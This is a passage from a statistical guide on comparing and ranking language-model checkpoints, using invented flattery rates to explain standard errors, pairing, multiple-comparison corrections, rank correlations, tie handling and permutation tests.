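Dividing the difference by this standard error gives its z-value. Miller (2024) starts from this calculation when comparing two language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Under the usual rule, a pair is resolved if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in 5% of comparisons when the true scores are equal.

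| Step (invented data) | Gap in A | Standard error | z | Gap in B | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 to C2 | +3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| C2 to C3 | +1 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −1 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| C3 to C4 | +5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | +4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| C4 to C5 | +1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | +3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| C5 to C6 | +8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | −1 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Source A resolves only one of the five steps between neighbouring checkpoints, the one from C5 to C6, and source B resolves none. Checkpoints further apart in training are easier to separate, because the gaps add up while the standard error stays about the same. Source A resolves none of the three steps from C1 to C4, but the total gap of 9 points is 3.5 standard errors. Of all 15 pairs, source A resolves 10 and source B resolves 7.

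The sources disagree on two pairs, C2 with C3 and C5 with C6, and both are unresolved in source B. The labelled conversations therefore give little reason to think that the prompt test has either pair in the wrong order.

### How often the observed order is right

Suppose one checkpoint really flatters more often than another. The measured difference is the true gap plus an error, which is roughly normal with an average of zero. The measured order is right unless the error is in the opposite direction and larger than the gap, so

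probability that the observed order is right = Φ(true gap / standard error of the difference)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability is 50% for a true gap of zero, 84% for a gap of one standard error and 97.5% for a gap of 1.96.

If the true rates in the invented example were the same as the measured ones, a new prompt test of the same size would get the direction of each of the five steps right with probabilities of 89%, 65%, 97%, 63% and 99.5%, respectively. On average, it would get 4.1 of the five right.

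The measured gap between two checkpoints can be a poor estimate of the true gap, especially when the developer looks only at pairs that passed the test. For example, if two checkpoints have true flattery rates of 15% and 16% and each is tested on 400 separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points. The measured gap must then exceed 5 points, five times the true gap, to pass. This happens in about 7% of tests, and in about one in seven of those the order is wrong. A resolved pair is therefore stronger evidence when the test was likely to detect a gap of a realistic size.

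### Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts

In source A, all six checkpoints answer the same 400 prompts, so the part of the sampling error that they share cancels in the difference. With r as the correlation between the two checkpoints' marks across prompts (1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other), the paired standard error is

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

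If the two checkpoints have equal standard errors, pairing their scores by prompt multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the paired scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts that standard error by 29%, as much as doubling the number of prompts would.

With yes-or-no marks, the developer can get the same result by counting. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the second checkpoint flatters, and c the share on which only the first does. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

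standard error of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose C5 and C6 both flatter on 64 of the 400 prompts, C5 alone on 24 and C6 alone on 56, which matches their scores of 22% and 30%. The standard error is then √((0.20 − 0.0064)/400), or 2.2 points instead of 3.1, and z rises from 2.6 to 3.6. If every other pair of neighbours also had a correlation of 0.5, the step from C3 to C4 would pass the 1.96 threshold too, with a z of 2.6. The two 1-point steps would stay far below it, with z values of 0.6 and 0.5.

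When prompts are grouped, the developer calculates this standard error from each group's average difference, as for a single score. Pairing isn't possible for Source B, because its conversations differ from one checkpoint to the next. It would be possible if every checkpoint replied to the same sample of users' messages.

How much pairing helps varies between tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their results on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a smaller benefit with six open models of about seven billion parameters. On 1,497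 shared exam questions, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference between the best and worst models from 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 pairs differed by more than 1.96 standard errors with or without pairing. Both studies measured correct answers, so a developer who tests flattery should calculate the correlation from the checkpoints' own replies instead of assuming 0.5.

### Why repeated answers help more with differences

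Pairing can't cancel the noise from randomly sampling replies, because each checkpoint samples its replies independently. C5's total variance per prompt was 0.172, of which this noise contributed 0.08. Even if another checkpoint had exactly the same probability of flattery on every prompt, its marks would therefore correlate with C5's at only about 0.53.

Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this remaining noise. In the example above, the variance of the paired difference is 0.194 per prompt. If answer noise contributes 0.08 for C5 and 0.09 for C6, only 0.024 comes from prompts on which the two checkpoints really behave differently. Ten answers to each of the 400 prompts would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 1.0. Ten answers per prompt reduced the standard error of C5's own score only from 2.1 points to 1.6. Repeated answers are much more useful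 for ranking similar checkpoints than for estimating one checkpoint's rate, although new prompts are still better when they are available.

Wang found that when models are paired, meaning compared question by question, noise from their answers is typically larger than noise from the questions. This seems to be common in tests with correct answers. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach a z-score of 1.96 without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

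He also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 real programming tasks. One run scored higher at every step of the plotted curves, but an unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a z of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5, but this compares stretches of the two runs rather than single checkpoints.

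### How many prompts a gap needs

Power is the probability that a test will resolve a pair with a given true gap. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, power is only about 50%, because the measured gap falls below the true one half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, since a normal error takes away more than 0.84 standard errors in 20% of cases. Solving for the number of prompts gives

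prompts per checkpoint = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

Miller gives a more general version that allows for pairing and for several answers per question. Pairing reduces the term in brackets by 2r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)). The table shows how many prompts are needed for 80% power when one checkpoint's true rate is 15%.

| Other checkpoint's true rate | Unpaired | Paired, correlation 0.5 |
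|---|---|---|
| 16% | about 20,500 | about 10,300 |
| 17% | about 5,300 | about 2,600 |
| 20% | about 900 | about 450 |
| 25% | about 250 | about 130 |

If the true rates of C2 and C3 are 15% and 16%, telling them apart would take about 50 times as many prompts as the developer has. With 400 prompts and a rate near 15%, the smallest gap the test would detect with 80% power is 7.7 points unpaired and 5.3 points paired. Developers can calculate this before choosing which checkpoints to compare. If they expect flattery to rise by 1 point between consecutive checkpoints, they would learn more by comparing checkpoints that are further apart than by adding a few hundred prompts.

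The uncertainty in a claim about stages of the run also includes the movement in score between neighbouring checkpoints, which is about 1.2 points for C5. If C6 moves as much, this alone gives the difference between C5 and C6 a standard error of 1.7 points, and using more prompts doesn't reduce it. Adding it to the unpaired noise raises the standard error of the difference from 3.1 to 3.5 points and lowers z from 2.6 to 2.3.

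### Testing several pairs

With five comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25% under the 1.96 rule. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, which allows 1% for each of the five steps and raises the threshold to 2.58. Without pairing, the step from C5 to C6 has a z of 2.59, which is just above the threshold and would have been below it if C6 had given one fewer flattering reply.

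The Holm correction is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It changes nothing in the example because the second-smallest p-value, for C3 to C4, is 0.07.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests found a difference between at least one of the six pairs in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but false positives tend to occur together in pairs that share a model.

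His six real models were tested on almost four times as many questions as the invented example, and their ranking was still very incomplete. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five pairs passed without correction, none of them neighbours in the ranking, and three of those five also passed with the Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of the three had a p-value of 0.003, and it just missed the threshold when he analysed the same data with a different, equally valid statistical model. Results this close to the threshold, including C5 to C6 in the example, are better reported with their z-values than only as resolved.

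The number of comparisons to correct for depends on which ones the developer would have been willing to report. Training order fixes the five adjacent steps before anyone sees a score, so correcting for five is fair if the developer planned to test only those. If the developer picks the largest gap after seeing the scores, or tests neighbours in the ranking, the scores have influenced the choice and the correction should cover all 15 pairs.

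### Intervals that hold for every pair

Simultaneous confidence intervals also show how large the differences could be. At the 95% level, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain their true differences at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval applies to only one pair.

The max-t method, which Li and Ni use, finds the necessary width from the largest error among all pairs. For the six checkpoints it works like this:

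1. Draw six random errors with the standard errors and correlations of the six scores.
2. Calculate all 15 differences between these errors and divide each by its standard error.
3. Record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the value that 95% of the recorded numbers stay below.

With independent errors of equal size, the threshold for six checkpoints is 2.85, the same as in Tukey's test. Each interval then extends 2.85 standard errors to either side of the measured difference. The unpaired interval for C5 and C6 runs from −0.8 to 16.8 points, which includes zero, so this pair is no longer resolved. The interval for C4 and C6 runs from 0.3 to 17.7 points, so that pair is resolved.

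| Rule, without pairing (invented data) | Threshold for z | Resolved in A | Resolved in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 15 pairs on its own | 1.96 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Five adjacent steps, Bonferroni | 2.58 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All 15 pairs, Tukey | 2.85 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Li and Ni checked the error rate on real data by shuffling the models' names within each question, so that no model was really better than another. At least one pair was falsely resolved in 5% to 7% of the shuffled versions, close to the intended 5%.

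### Confidence sets for ranks

The resolved pairs give a range of possible ranks for each checkpoint, counting up from the lowest-scoring checkpoint. The lowest possible rank is one plus the number of checkpoints that score clearly lower. The highest is the total number of checkpoints minus the number that score clearly higher. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) proves that if the pairs come from Tukey's test at the 95% level, the probability that every range contains its checkpoint's true rank is at least 95%.

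| Checkpoint (invented data) | Rank in A | Possible ranks in A | Rank in B | Possible ranks in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1–3 | 1 | 1–4 |
| C2 | 2 | 1–5 | 3 | 1–6 |
| C3 | 3 | 1–5 | 2 | 1–5 |
| C4 | 4 | 2–5 | 4 | 1–6 |
| C5 | 5 | 2–6 | 6 | 3–6 |
| C6 | 6 | 5–6 | 5 | 2–6 |

A checkpoint could be the most flattering if its range in the same table includes rank 6. This is true of only C5 and C6 in source A, but of every checkpoint except C1 and C3 in source B.

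These sets are wide because they cover the ranks of all six checkpoints at once. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) also describe a marginal confidence set in *csranks*, a software package for uncertain rankings. It covers the rank of one checkpoint chosen in advance, so it needs only the comparisons that involve that checkpoint. If the developer had planned from the start to ask only about C6, there would be five comparisons, all of which pass the Bonferroni threshold of 2.58 in source A. The marginal set for C6 would then contain only rank 6. The developer can't claim 95% confidence in six marginal sets together, or in the marginal set for C6 if they chose C6 because it came last.

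The methods in *csranks* also allow for correlated scores, so they work with checkpoints that answer the same prompts. Tukey's threshold assumes independent errors.

A simpler method is to resample the prompts many times, rank the checkpoints each time and report the middle 95% of each checkpoint's ranks. These ranges can be too narrow because resampling starts from the measured scores, so a gap that arose by chance counts as real. Al Mohamad and colleagues report that such intervals, and some Bayesian ones, miss the true ranks too often when the true scores are equal or nearly equal. This is likely to affect checkpoints close together in training.

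Even valid rank sets account only for the sources of noise included in their calculation. Li and Ni calculated rank sets from two of their four prompt wordings and compared them with the ranks under the other two. The sets contained every model's rank in at most two of the six possible splits.

### Posterior probabilities

Some developers would rather know how likely it is that C6 really flatters more often than C5. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability, but it needs a prior, which states how plausible each true gap was before the test. Z-values and confidence intervals don't give this probability, because they describe how a method performs over repeated samples.

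With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the observed order is right is

Φ(measured gap / standard error of the difference)

This formula uses the measured gap to give the probability that the true order matches the measured one, provided that the prior is reasonable. It looks like the earlier formula, which gives the probability that a test will get the order right when the true gap is known. For source A without pairing, the five steps have posterior probabilities of 89%, 65%, 97%, 63% and 99.5%.

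The prior can change these probabilities noticeably. If the developer's prior for the true gap between neighbours is centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the z-value inside Φ is multiplied by τ/√(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the difference. With τ = 3 points, the probability that C6 is above C5 falls from 99.5% to 96%. A developer who reports posterior probabilities should therefore also report the prior.

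The full ranking from source A is less likely to be right than any single pair in it. The steps from C2 to C3 and from C4 to C5 share no checkpoint, so with the flat prior their errors are independent. The probability that both are in the right order is 0.65 × 0.63, or about 41%. The probability that the full ranking is right is lower still, because the other pairs must also be in the right order.

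*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates posterior rankings for 54 language models from almost 30,000 attempts at tasks such as programming and web browsing. For many pairs of neighbouring models, the probability that one ranks above the other was still near 50%. The aim was to rank the models independently of their scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools, but most tests had only two or three scaffolds. The paper estimates that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a test's model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, adding prompts can't remove seed noise from a ranking of checkpoints.

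### A partial order

The resolved pairs usually give only a partial order, in which some checkpoints have a known order and others don't. Under Tukey's rule, source A shows that C1 flatters less than C4, C5 and C6, and that C2, C3 and C4 flatter less than C6. Of the 720 possible orders of the six checkpoints, 52 fit these results. Source B resolves three pairs, and 150 orders fit those.

Treating unresolved pairs as ties and grouping the checkpoints into levels leads to contradictions. In source A, the test doesn't resolve C5 from C4 or from C6. If both pairs were ties, C4 and C6 would flatter equally often, yet the test does resolve C4 from C6. So at least one of the two pairs must really differ, but we can't tell which from the data.

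An unresolved pair means only that the test was too noisy to establish the order. For C4 and C5, the ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to 6.7 points, which includes a tie but also differences large enough to matter. To claim that two checkpoints flatter about equally often, the developer has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. With 400 unpaired prompts, the interval for C4 and C5 is more than 11 points wide, so it cannot fit within that range.

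## Choosing a rank correlation and handling ties

For the same six checkpoints in the invented example, the developer could report a tau of 0.73 or a rho of 0.89. If unresolved pairs count as ties, other standard measures range from 0.13 to 1. Because the choice of measure can change the result this much, a developer should make it before seeing the scores.

### What one error costs

The table starts from two identical rankings of six checkpoints and changes one of them.

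| Change | Discordant pairs | tau | rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Swap three separate pairs of neighbours | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Move one checkpoint three places | 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Move the first checkpoint to last place | 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Swap the first and last checkpoints | 9 | −0.20 | −0.43 |

If two rankings of six checkpoints are identical, moving one checkpoint by k places in one ranking creates k discordant pairs, which lowers tau by 2k/15. The squared rank differences then add up to k² + k, which lowers rho by (k² + k)/35. Tau therefore falls more than rho for moves of up to three places, and less for moves of four or five.

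The main argument for rho is that it penalises large differences in rank most, and these are more likely to be real disagreements because noise mostly swaps checkpoints with similar scores. However, rho can be high even when both rankings only separate early checkpoints from late ones and disagree about everything in between.

Tau is easier to check, because the developer can list the discordant pairs and see whether either source resolves them. It also converts directly into decision accuracy. However, tau is coarser than rho, with only 16 possible values for six checkpoints compared with 36. Coarseness can matter even with more items. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 21 automatic quality scores ranked 14 machine translation systems compared with human raters. Decision accuracy, which is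 tau on another scale, took only 11 values across the 21 scores, and five of the scores shared the same value.

For four to eight checkpoints, tau is usually the better main measure, because readers can trace it back to particular pairs of checkpoints. Rho is a useful addition if ranking a checkpoint far out of place would be especially harmful.

### Four ways to count ties

Two checkpoints can have exactly the same score, especially if a source has few prompts or a coarse scale. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T_A the number of pairs tied only in source A, and T_B the number tied only in source B. Three common measures differ only in what they divide by:

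tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_A)(C + D + T_B))

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau-a, Kendall's original formula, divides by all pairs, so it can't reach 1 if there are any ties. Kendall's later version, tau-b, can reach 1 if both sources tie the same pairs. Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, leaves out every pair that is tied in either source. All three are equal when there are no ties.

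For rho, the usual method gives tied checkpoints the average of the ranks they share and then calculates the ordinary correlation. Another method breaks the ties at random and averages rho over all the possible results. This needs no simulation, because each tied checkpoint's rank averages out to the shared rank. If r_i and s_i are the shared ranks of checkpoint i in the two sources, the average is

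rho-a = 12 × (sum of r_i × s_i) / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1)/(n − 1)

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) introduced rho-a as a faster alternative to tau-a for comparing brain activity with computer models. Rho-a is the average Spearman's rho under random tie-breaking, and tau-a is the average Kendall's tau. Random tie-breaking is equally likely to make a tied pair concordant or discordant, so on average the pair adds nothing to C − D.

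*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example of how far these measures can diverge. Human raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders every untied pair correctly but breaks the four-way tie. The table adds both versions of rho to the paper's figures.

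| Measure | Metric that keeps the tie | Metric that orders the tied items |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| rho, average ranks | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| rho-a, random tie-breaking | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Share of pairs judged the same, ties included | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Which metric is better depends on what the tie means. If expert raters found no errors in any of the four translations, the tie is evidence that they are equally good, and the metric that orders them is wrong about six pairs. Deutsch and colleagues have this case in mind when they recommend the measure in the last row, which gives credit for matching ties. If the raters couldn't tell the four apart, there is no evidence that the metric's order is wrong.

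### Unresolved pairs: raw order or ties

Exact ties are rare when each score comes from 400 prompts, but unresolved pairs are common. The developer can keep the raw order of these pairs or treat them as ties. In the invented example, this choice changes the result more than switching between tau and rho does.

| Unresolved pairs (invented data) | Concordant | Discordant | tau-a | tau-b | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
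| Keep the raw order | 13 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Count as ties, threshold 1.96 | 7 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Count as ties, Tukey's threshold | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1 |

Keeping the raw order uses all the data, including weak evidence such as the 1-point step from C4 to C5 in the prompt test, but it counts nearly random orderings as much as clear differences. Counting unresolved pairs as ties avoids this, but treats a gap just below the threshold the same as no gap at all. The result also depends heavily on the sample size, since more prompts would turn many of the ties back into ordered pairs. Rho can't be used with this method because the ties can contradict each other, as they do for C4, C5 and C6 in source A, and no set of ranks can represent them.

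*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) measured how leaving out unresolved pairs affects agreement. It compared automatic translation metrics with human ratings on 3,344 pairs of systems. The best metric, COMET, agreed with the raters on 83.4% of all pairs, 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs that the human ratings separated at the 5% level, and 99.2% of the 1,176 pairs separated at the 0.1% level. These percentages correspond to tau values of 0.67, 0.93 and 0.98.

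Part of this rise comes from removing pairs whose human order was mostly noise. The rest comes from removing hard pairs, because systems that people can easily tell apart are usually easier for a metric to rank too. On the 541 pairs that passed the 5% level but not the 0.1% level, COMET's order matched the human order in 90.6% of them. A figure based only on resolved pairs therefore measures agreement on large differences, and it should be reported with the number of pairs.

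### How each choice can be exploited

Gamma is the easiest of these measures to inflate. In the invented example it is 1 under Tukey's threshold, but it is computed from only two pairs, C1 with C5 and C1 with C6. A developer could get a gamma of 1 by making the threshold stricter or the test smaller until only the most obvious pairs remain. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, a study of how well people judge their own memory, also lists instability as a known problem with gamma, which varies widely between two halves of the same test.

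If every pair is tied in one source, gamma, tau-b and ordinary rho are all 0/0 and so undefined. Dropping such cases from an average can inflate it. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by sorting an automatic metric's scores into a few wide bins. For many sentences, all the translations then received the same score, so those sentences were left out of the average. The average tau-b of the rest was much higher, although the metric had only become coarser. A developer who averages tau-b over several behaviours should therefore report how many were undefined. *The Relationship between Dispositional Mindfulness and Relative Accuracy of Judgments of Learning* does this for gamma, reporting that five participants were excluded because they had too few usable values.

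Giving credit for shared ties, as in the last row of the translation example, can also inflate agreement when data are scarce. With only ten prompts and ten conversations per checkpoint, neither source in the invented example would be likely to resolve any pair. Both would then tie all 15 pairs, and the measured agreement would be 100%. Credit for shared ties is therefore appropriate only when the ties are real findings.

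A developer can exploit the raw order by drawing new samples of conversations. Suppose C2 and C3 really flatter equally often in ordinary conversations, and so do C5 and C6. Each new sample then has about a one-in-four chance of putting both pairs in the same order as the prompt test. If the developer draws four samples and reports the best one, the chance that both pairs match rises to 68%.

Counting ties in only one source as errors allows a different trick, which is to break ties at random. Translation researchers used such a rule for several years, and Deutsch and colleagues found that one metric with many ties could raise its correlation from −0.34 to about 0.15 this way.

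The safest approach for a handful of checkpoints is to report tau from the raw order, or tau-b if there are exact ties, along with how many pairs are resolved in both sources and how many of those are concordant. In the invented example, tau is 0.73, and two of the 15 pairs are resolved in both sources under Tukey's threshold, both of them concordant. These figures show that the sources don't clearly contradict each other and how little clear evidence there is.

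### Partial credit for uncertain pairs

Thompson and colleagues avoid choosing between raw order and ties. For each pair, they calculate a one-sided p-value in each source, which is near 0 if one item clearly scores higher, near 1 if the other does, and near 0.5 if the source can't separate them. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_A − p_B|)

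In the invented example it is 0.89, compared with a decision accuracy of 0.87. The discordant pair C2 and C3 now counts as 0.33 of a disagreement instead of a whole one, because the order is uncertain in both sources. C5 and C6 count as 0.64. The concordant pair C4 and C5 counts as 0.24 of a disagreement, because the conversations separate the two checkpoints more clearly than the prompt test does.

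On translation data, soft accuracy gave 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than decision accuracy, and the organisers of a yearly comparison of metrics adopted it in 2024. Soft accuracy is harder to interpret when checkpoints are noisy. If all the checkpoints behaved identically and the scores differed only by noise, two independent sources would have an average soft accuracy of 0.67, compared with an average decision accuracy of 0.5. Soft accuracy would be that high because both p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and would differ by a third on average.

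### Weighting errors by their size

Tau and rho ignore the size of the performance gaps between checkpoints, so robotics researchers often use a measure that includes it. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* whether a simulator ranks robot control programs, called policies, in the same order as real trials. They argue that swapping two policies that perform almost equally well is often noise, while swapping a good policy with a bad one is a failure of the simulator.

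Their measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let y_i be the real success rate of policy i:

1. For each pair that the two sources order differently, record the real gap |y_i − y_j|. For every other pair, record 0.
2. For each policy, take the largest gap recorded for any pair that includes it.
3. Average these largest gaps over all policies.

The result is 0 if the order is perfect, and lower is better. (In the exact formula, a tie in the simulator counts only against the worse policy of the pair.)

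To compute MMRV, we must treat one source as the truth. If we use the labelled conversations in the invented example, both discordant pairs have a gap of 1 point. The largest gaps for C1 to C6 are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the MMRV is 0.7 points. If we use the prompt test instead, C5 and C6 are 8 points apart and the MMRV is 3.0 points. Neither source of flattery scores is as obvious a choice of truth as a robot's real success rate, so a developer who uses MMRV should name the reference source and explain the choice.

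MMRV does not depend on how large the gap between two policies is in the other source. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and its simulator ranked them correctly in eight. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. The MMRV for this pair is 5 points, the size of the real gap, even though the simulated gap was 36 points in the wrong direction.

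MMRV also depends on how much the checkpoints differ. If they all perform almost equally well, it is small even when the ranking is useless. In the invented example, with the conversations as the truth, a completely reversed ranking would have an MMRV of 7.5 points, which can be compared with the 0.7.

When there are few items to rank, some researchers pool them across tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a test of how well robots learn from human demonstrations, calculates rho over 16 combinations of method and task, but calculates MMRV separately within each task. Pooling gives rho more data, but differences between tasks can hide ranking errors within them. Suppose two sources each score four methods on four tasks. They agree on which tasks are easier, and the scores for different tasks don't overlap. Even if the two sources rank the methods in opposite orders within every task, the pooled rho is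 0.88. A developer who pools several behaviours measured on the same checkpoints faces the same problem.

### When only the best checkpoint matters

A developer needs the full ranking of checkpoints to find out when flattery grew or whether a prompt test measures it. Deciding which checkpoint to release only requires finding a good one, so ranking errors among checkpoints nobody would release don't matter.

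*RACE* uses two measures for this. Hit@K is the share of training runs in which the truly best checkpoint is among the K with the highest scores. Regret is the performance lost by trusting the score:

regret = performance of the best checkpoint − performance of the selected checkpoint

The normalised regret is the regret divided by the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. It is 0 if the score selects the best checkpoint and 1 if it selects the worst.

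In the invented example, C1 is the least flattering checkpoint in both sources, so a developer who selects it using the prompt test has a regret of 0 when measured on the conversations. A developer looking for the most flattering checkpoint to study further would choose C6 from the prompt test, but C5 is the most flattering in the conversations. Hit@1 is then 0, but the regret is only 1 point, or 0.11 after normalising.

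For a single run, regret is more useful than Hit@K. Hit@K can only be 0 or 1 for one run, and a miss may be harmless if the top two checkpoints are almost equal. Hit@K helps in deciding how many candidates to retest if there are enough runs to average over. Regret should be given in points as well as in normalised form, because normalising makes a small loss look large when all the checkpoints perform similarly.

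### What the RACE study found

In its simulated experiments, *RACE* trained policies for eight robot tasks with ten seeds each and ranked 12 checkpoints from every run. The true performance of each checkpoint was its success rate over 200 trials. The new score needs no trials. It compares the actions a checkpoint predicts with those in ten recorded successes, ignores deviations within the normal range, and gives less weight to everything after a large deviation. The table compares this score with three existing ones, using demonstrations left out of training as the recordings. All values are averages over the eight tasks.

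| Score | rho | MMRV | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.030 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Distance from experts' usual actions | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Training loss on unseen demonstrations | 0.52 | 0.042 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Squared error of predicted actions | −0.22 | 0.122 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A random choice would give a Hit@1 of 0.08 and a Hit@3 of 0.25. The new score has the best average on every measure, but its lead over the training loss is uncertain. Their 95% intervals for MMRV overlap, at 0.012 to 0.053 for the new score and 0.011 to 0.088 for the loss. The researchers also tuned some settings for each task. With the same settings for all tasks and types of recording, the average rho fell from 0.80 to 0.69, while MMRV rose only from 0.033 to 0.038.

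With recordings of another policy's successes in place of the demonstrations, the new score still had a rho of 0.79, while the training loss's rho fell to −0.10. The exact averages are less certain because the detailed results for these recordings give identical figures for the new score on two tasks, which may be a copying error.

Single-task results show why one measure can't replace another. On a sorting task, the training loss ranked the checkpoints almost backwards, with a rho of −0.89 and an MMRV of 0.073. On a coffee-making task, the new score had a rho of 0.59 but a slightly worse MMRV, 0.076. MMRV values therefore can't be compared across tasks with different spreads of performance. On a pouring task, the new score had a rho of 0.80 but didn't rank the best checkpoint first in any of the ten runs, and ranked it in the top three in only six.

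The researchers tested ten checkpoints per task on real robots, with 30 trials per checkpoint. With success rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the measured best checkpoint may not be the true best. A developer who picks the least flattering of six checkpoints faces the same problem. Retesting only the two or three leading checkpoints on new prompts takes less work than retesting all six, and it gives an estimate of the winner's flattery rate that the first selection hasn't biased.

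## Checking what a handful of checkpoints can show by chance

Two unrelated sources will sometimes rank six checkpoints in nearly the same order by chance. A permutation test calculates how often this happens by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement under every possible ordering of the checkpoints. With so few checkpoints, a computer can list every ordering.

### Listing every ordering

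The test starts from the null hypothesis that the two sources are unrelated. If they are, every ordering of the checkpoints in source B is equally likely, whatever their order in source A. The test then takes three steps:

1. List all n! orderings of the n checkpoints (n! is n × (n − 1) × ... × 1).
2. Count the discordant pairs between each ordering and source A's order.
3. Find the share of orderings whose tau is at least as far from zero as the observed tau. This share is the two-sided p-value.

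Four checkpoints have only 24 orderings, so we can do this by hand. Source A's order is 1234.

| Discordant pairs | Orderings in source B | Number | tau | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1234 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1243, 1324, 2134 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1342, 1423, 2143, 2314, 3124 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1432, 2341, 2413, 3142, 3214, 4123 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2431, 3241, 3412, 4132, 4213 | 5 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
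| 5 | 3421, 4231, 4312 | 3 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4321 | 1 | −1 | 0.083 |

With four checkpoints, a perfect match between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, because two of the 24 possible orderings, the perfect match and its exact reverse, give a tau that far from zero. Four checkpoints therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided test. Yang and colleagues' scores for four OLMo checkpoints give a tau of 0.67 between two sycophancy tests, which has a p-value of 0.33.

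### How many checkpoints the test needs

StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, a help page for a statistics program, explains how to build up the counts for more checkpoints without listing the orderings. Adding an mth checkpoint to an ordering of m − 1 creates between 0 and m − 1 new discordant pairs, depending on where it goes, and each number is equally common. The counts for three checkpoints are 1, 2, 2, 1. Adding up four copies of this list, each shifted one place further, gives 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3, 1 for four checkpoints. OEIS's *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the counts for larger n.

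| Checkpoints | Orderings | Two-sided p of a perfect match | Most discordant pairs with p below 0.05 | tau at that number | p at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none possible | – | – |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none possible | – | – |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0028 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | 0.017 |
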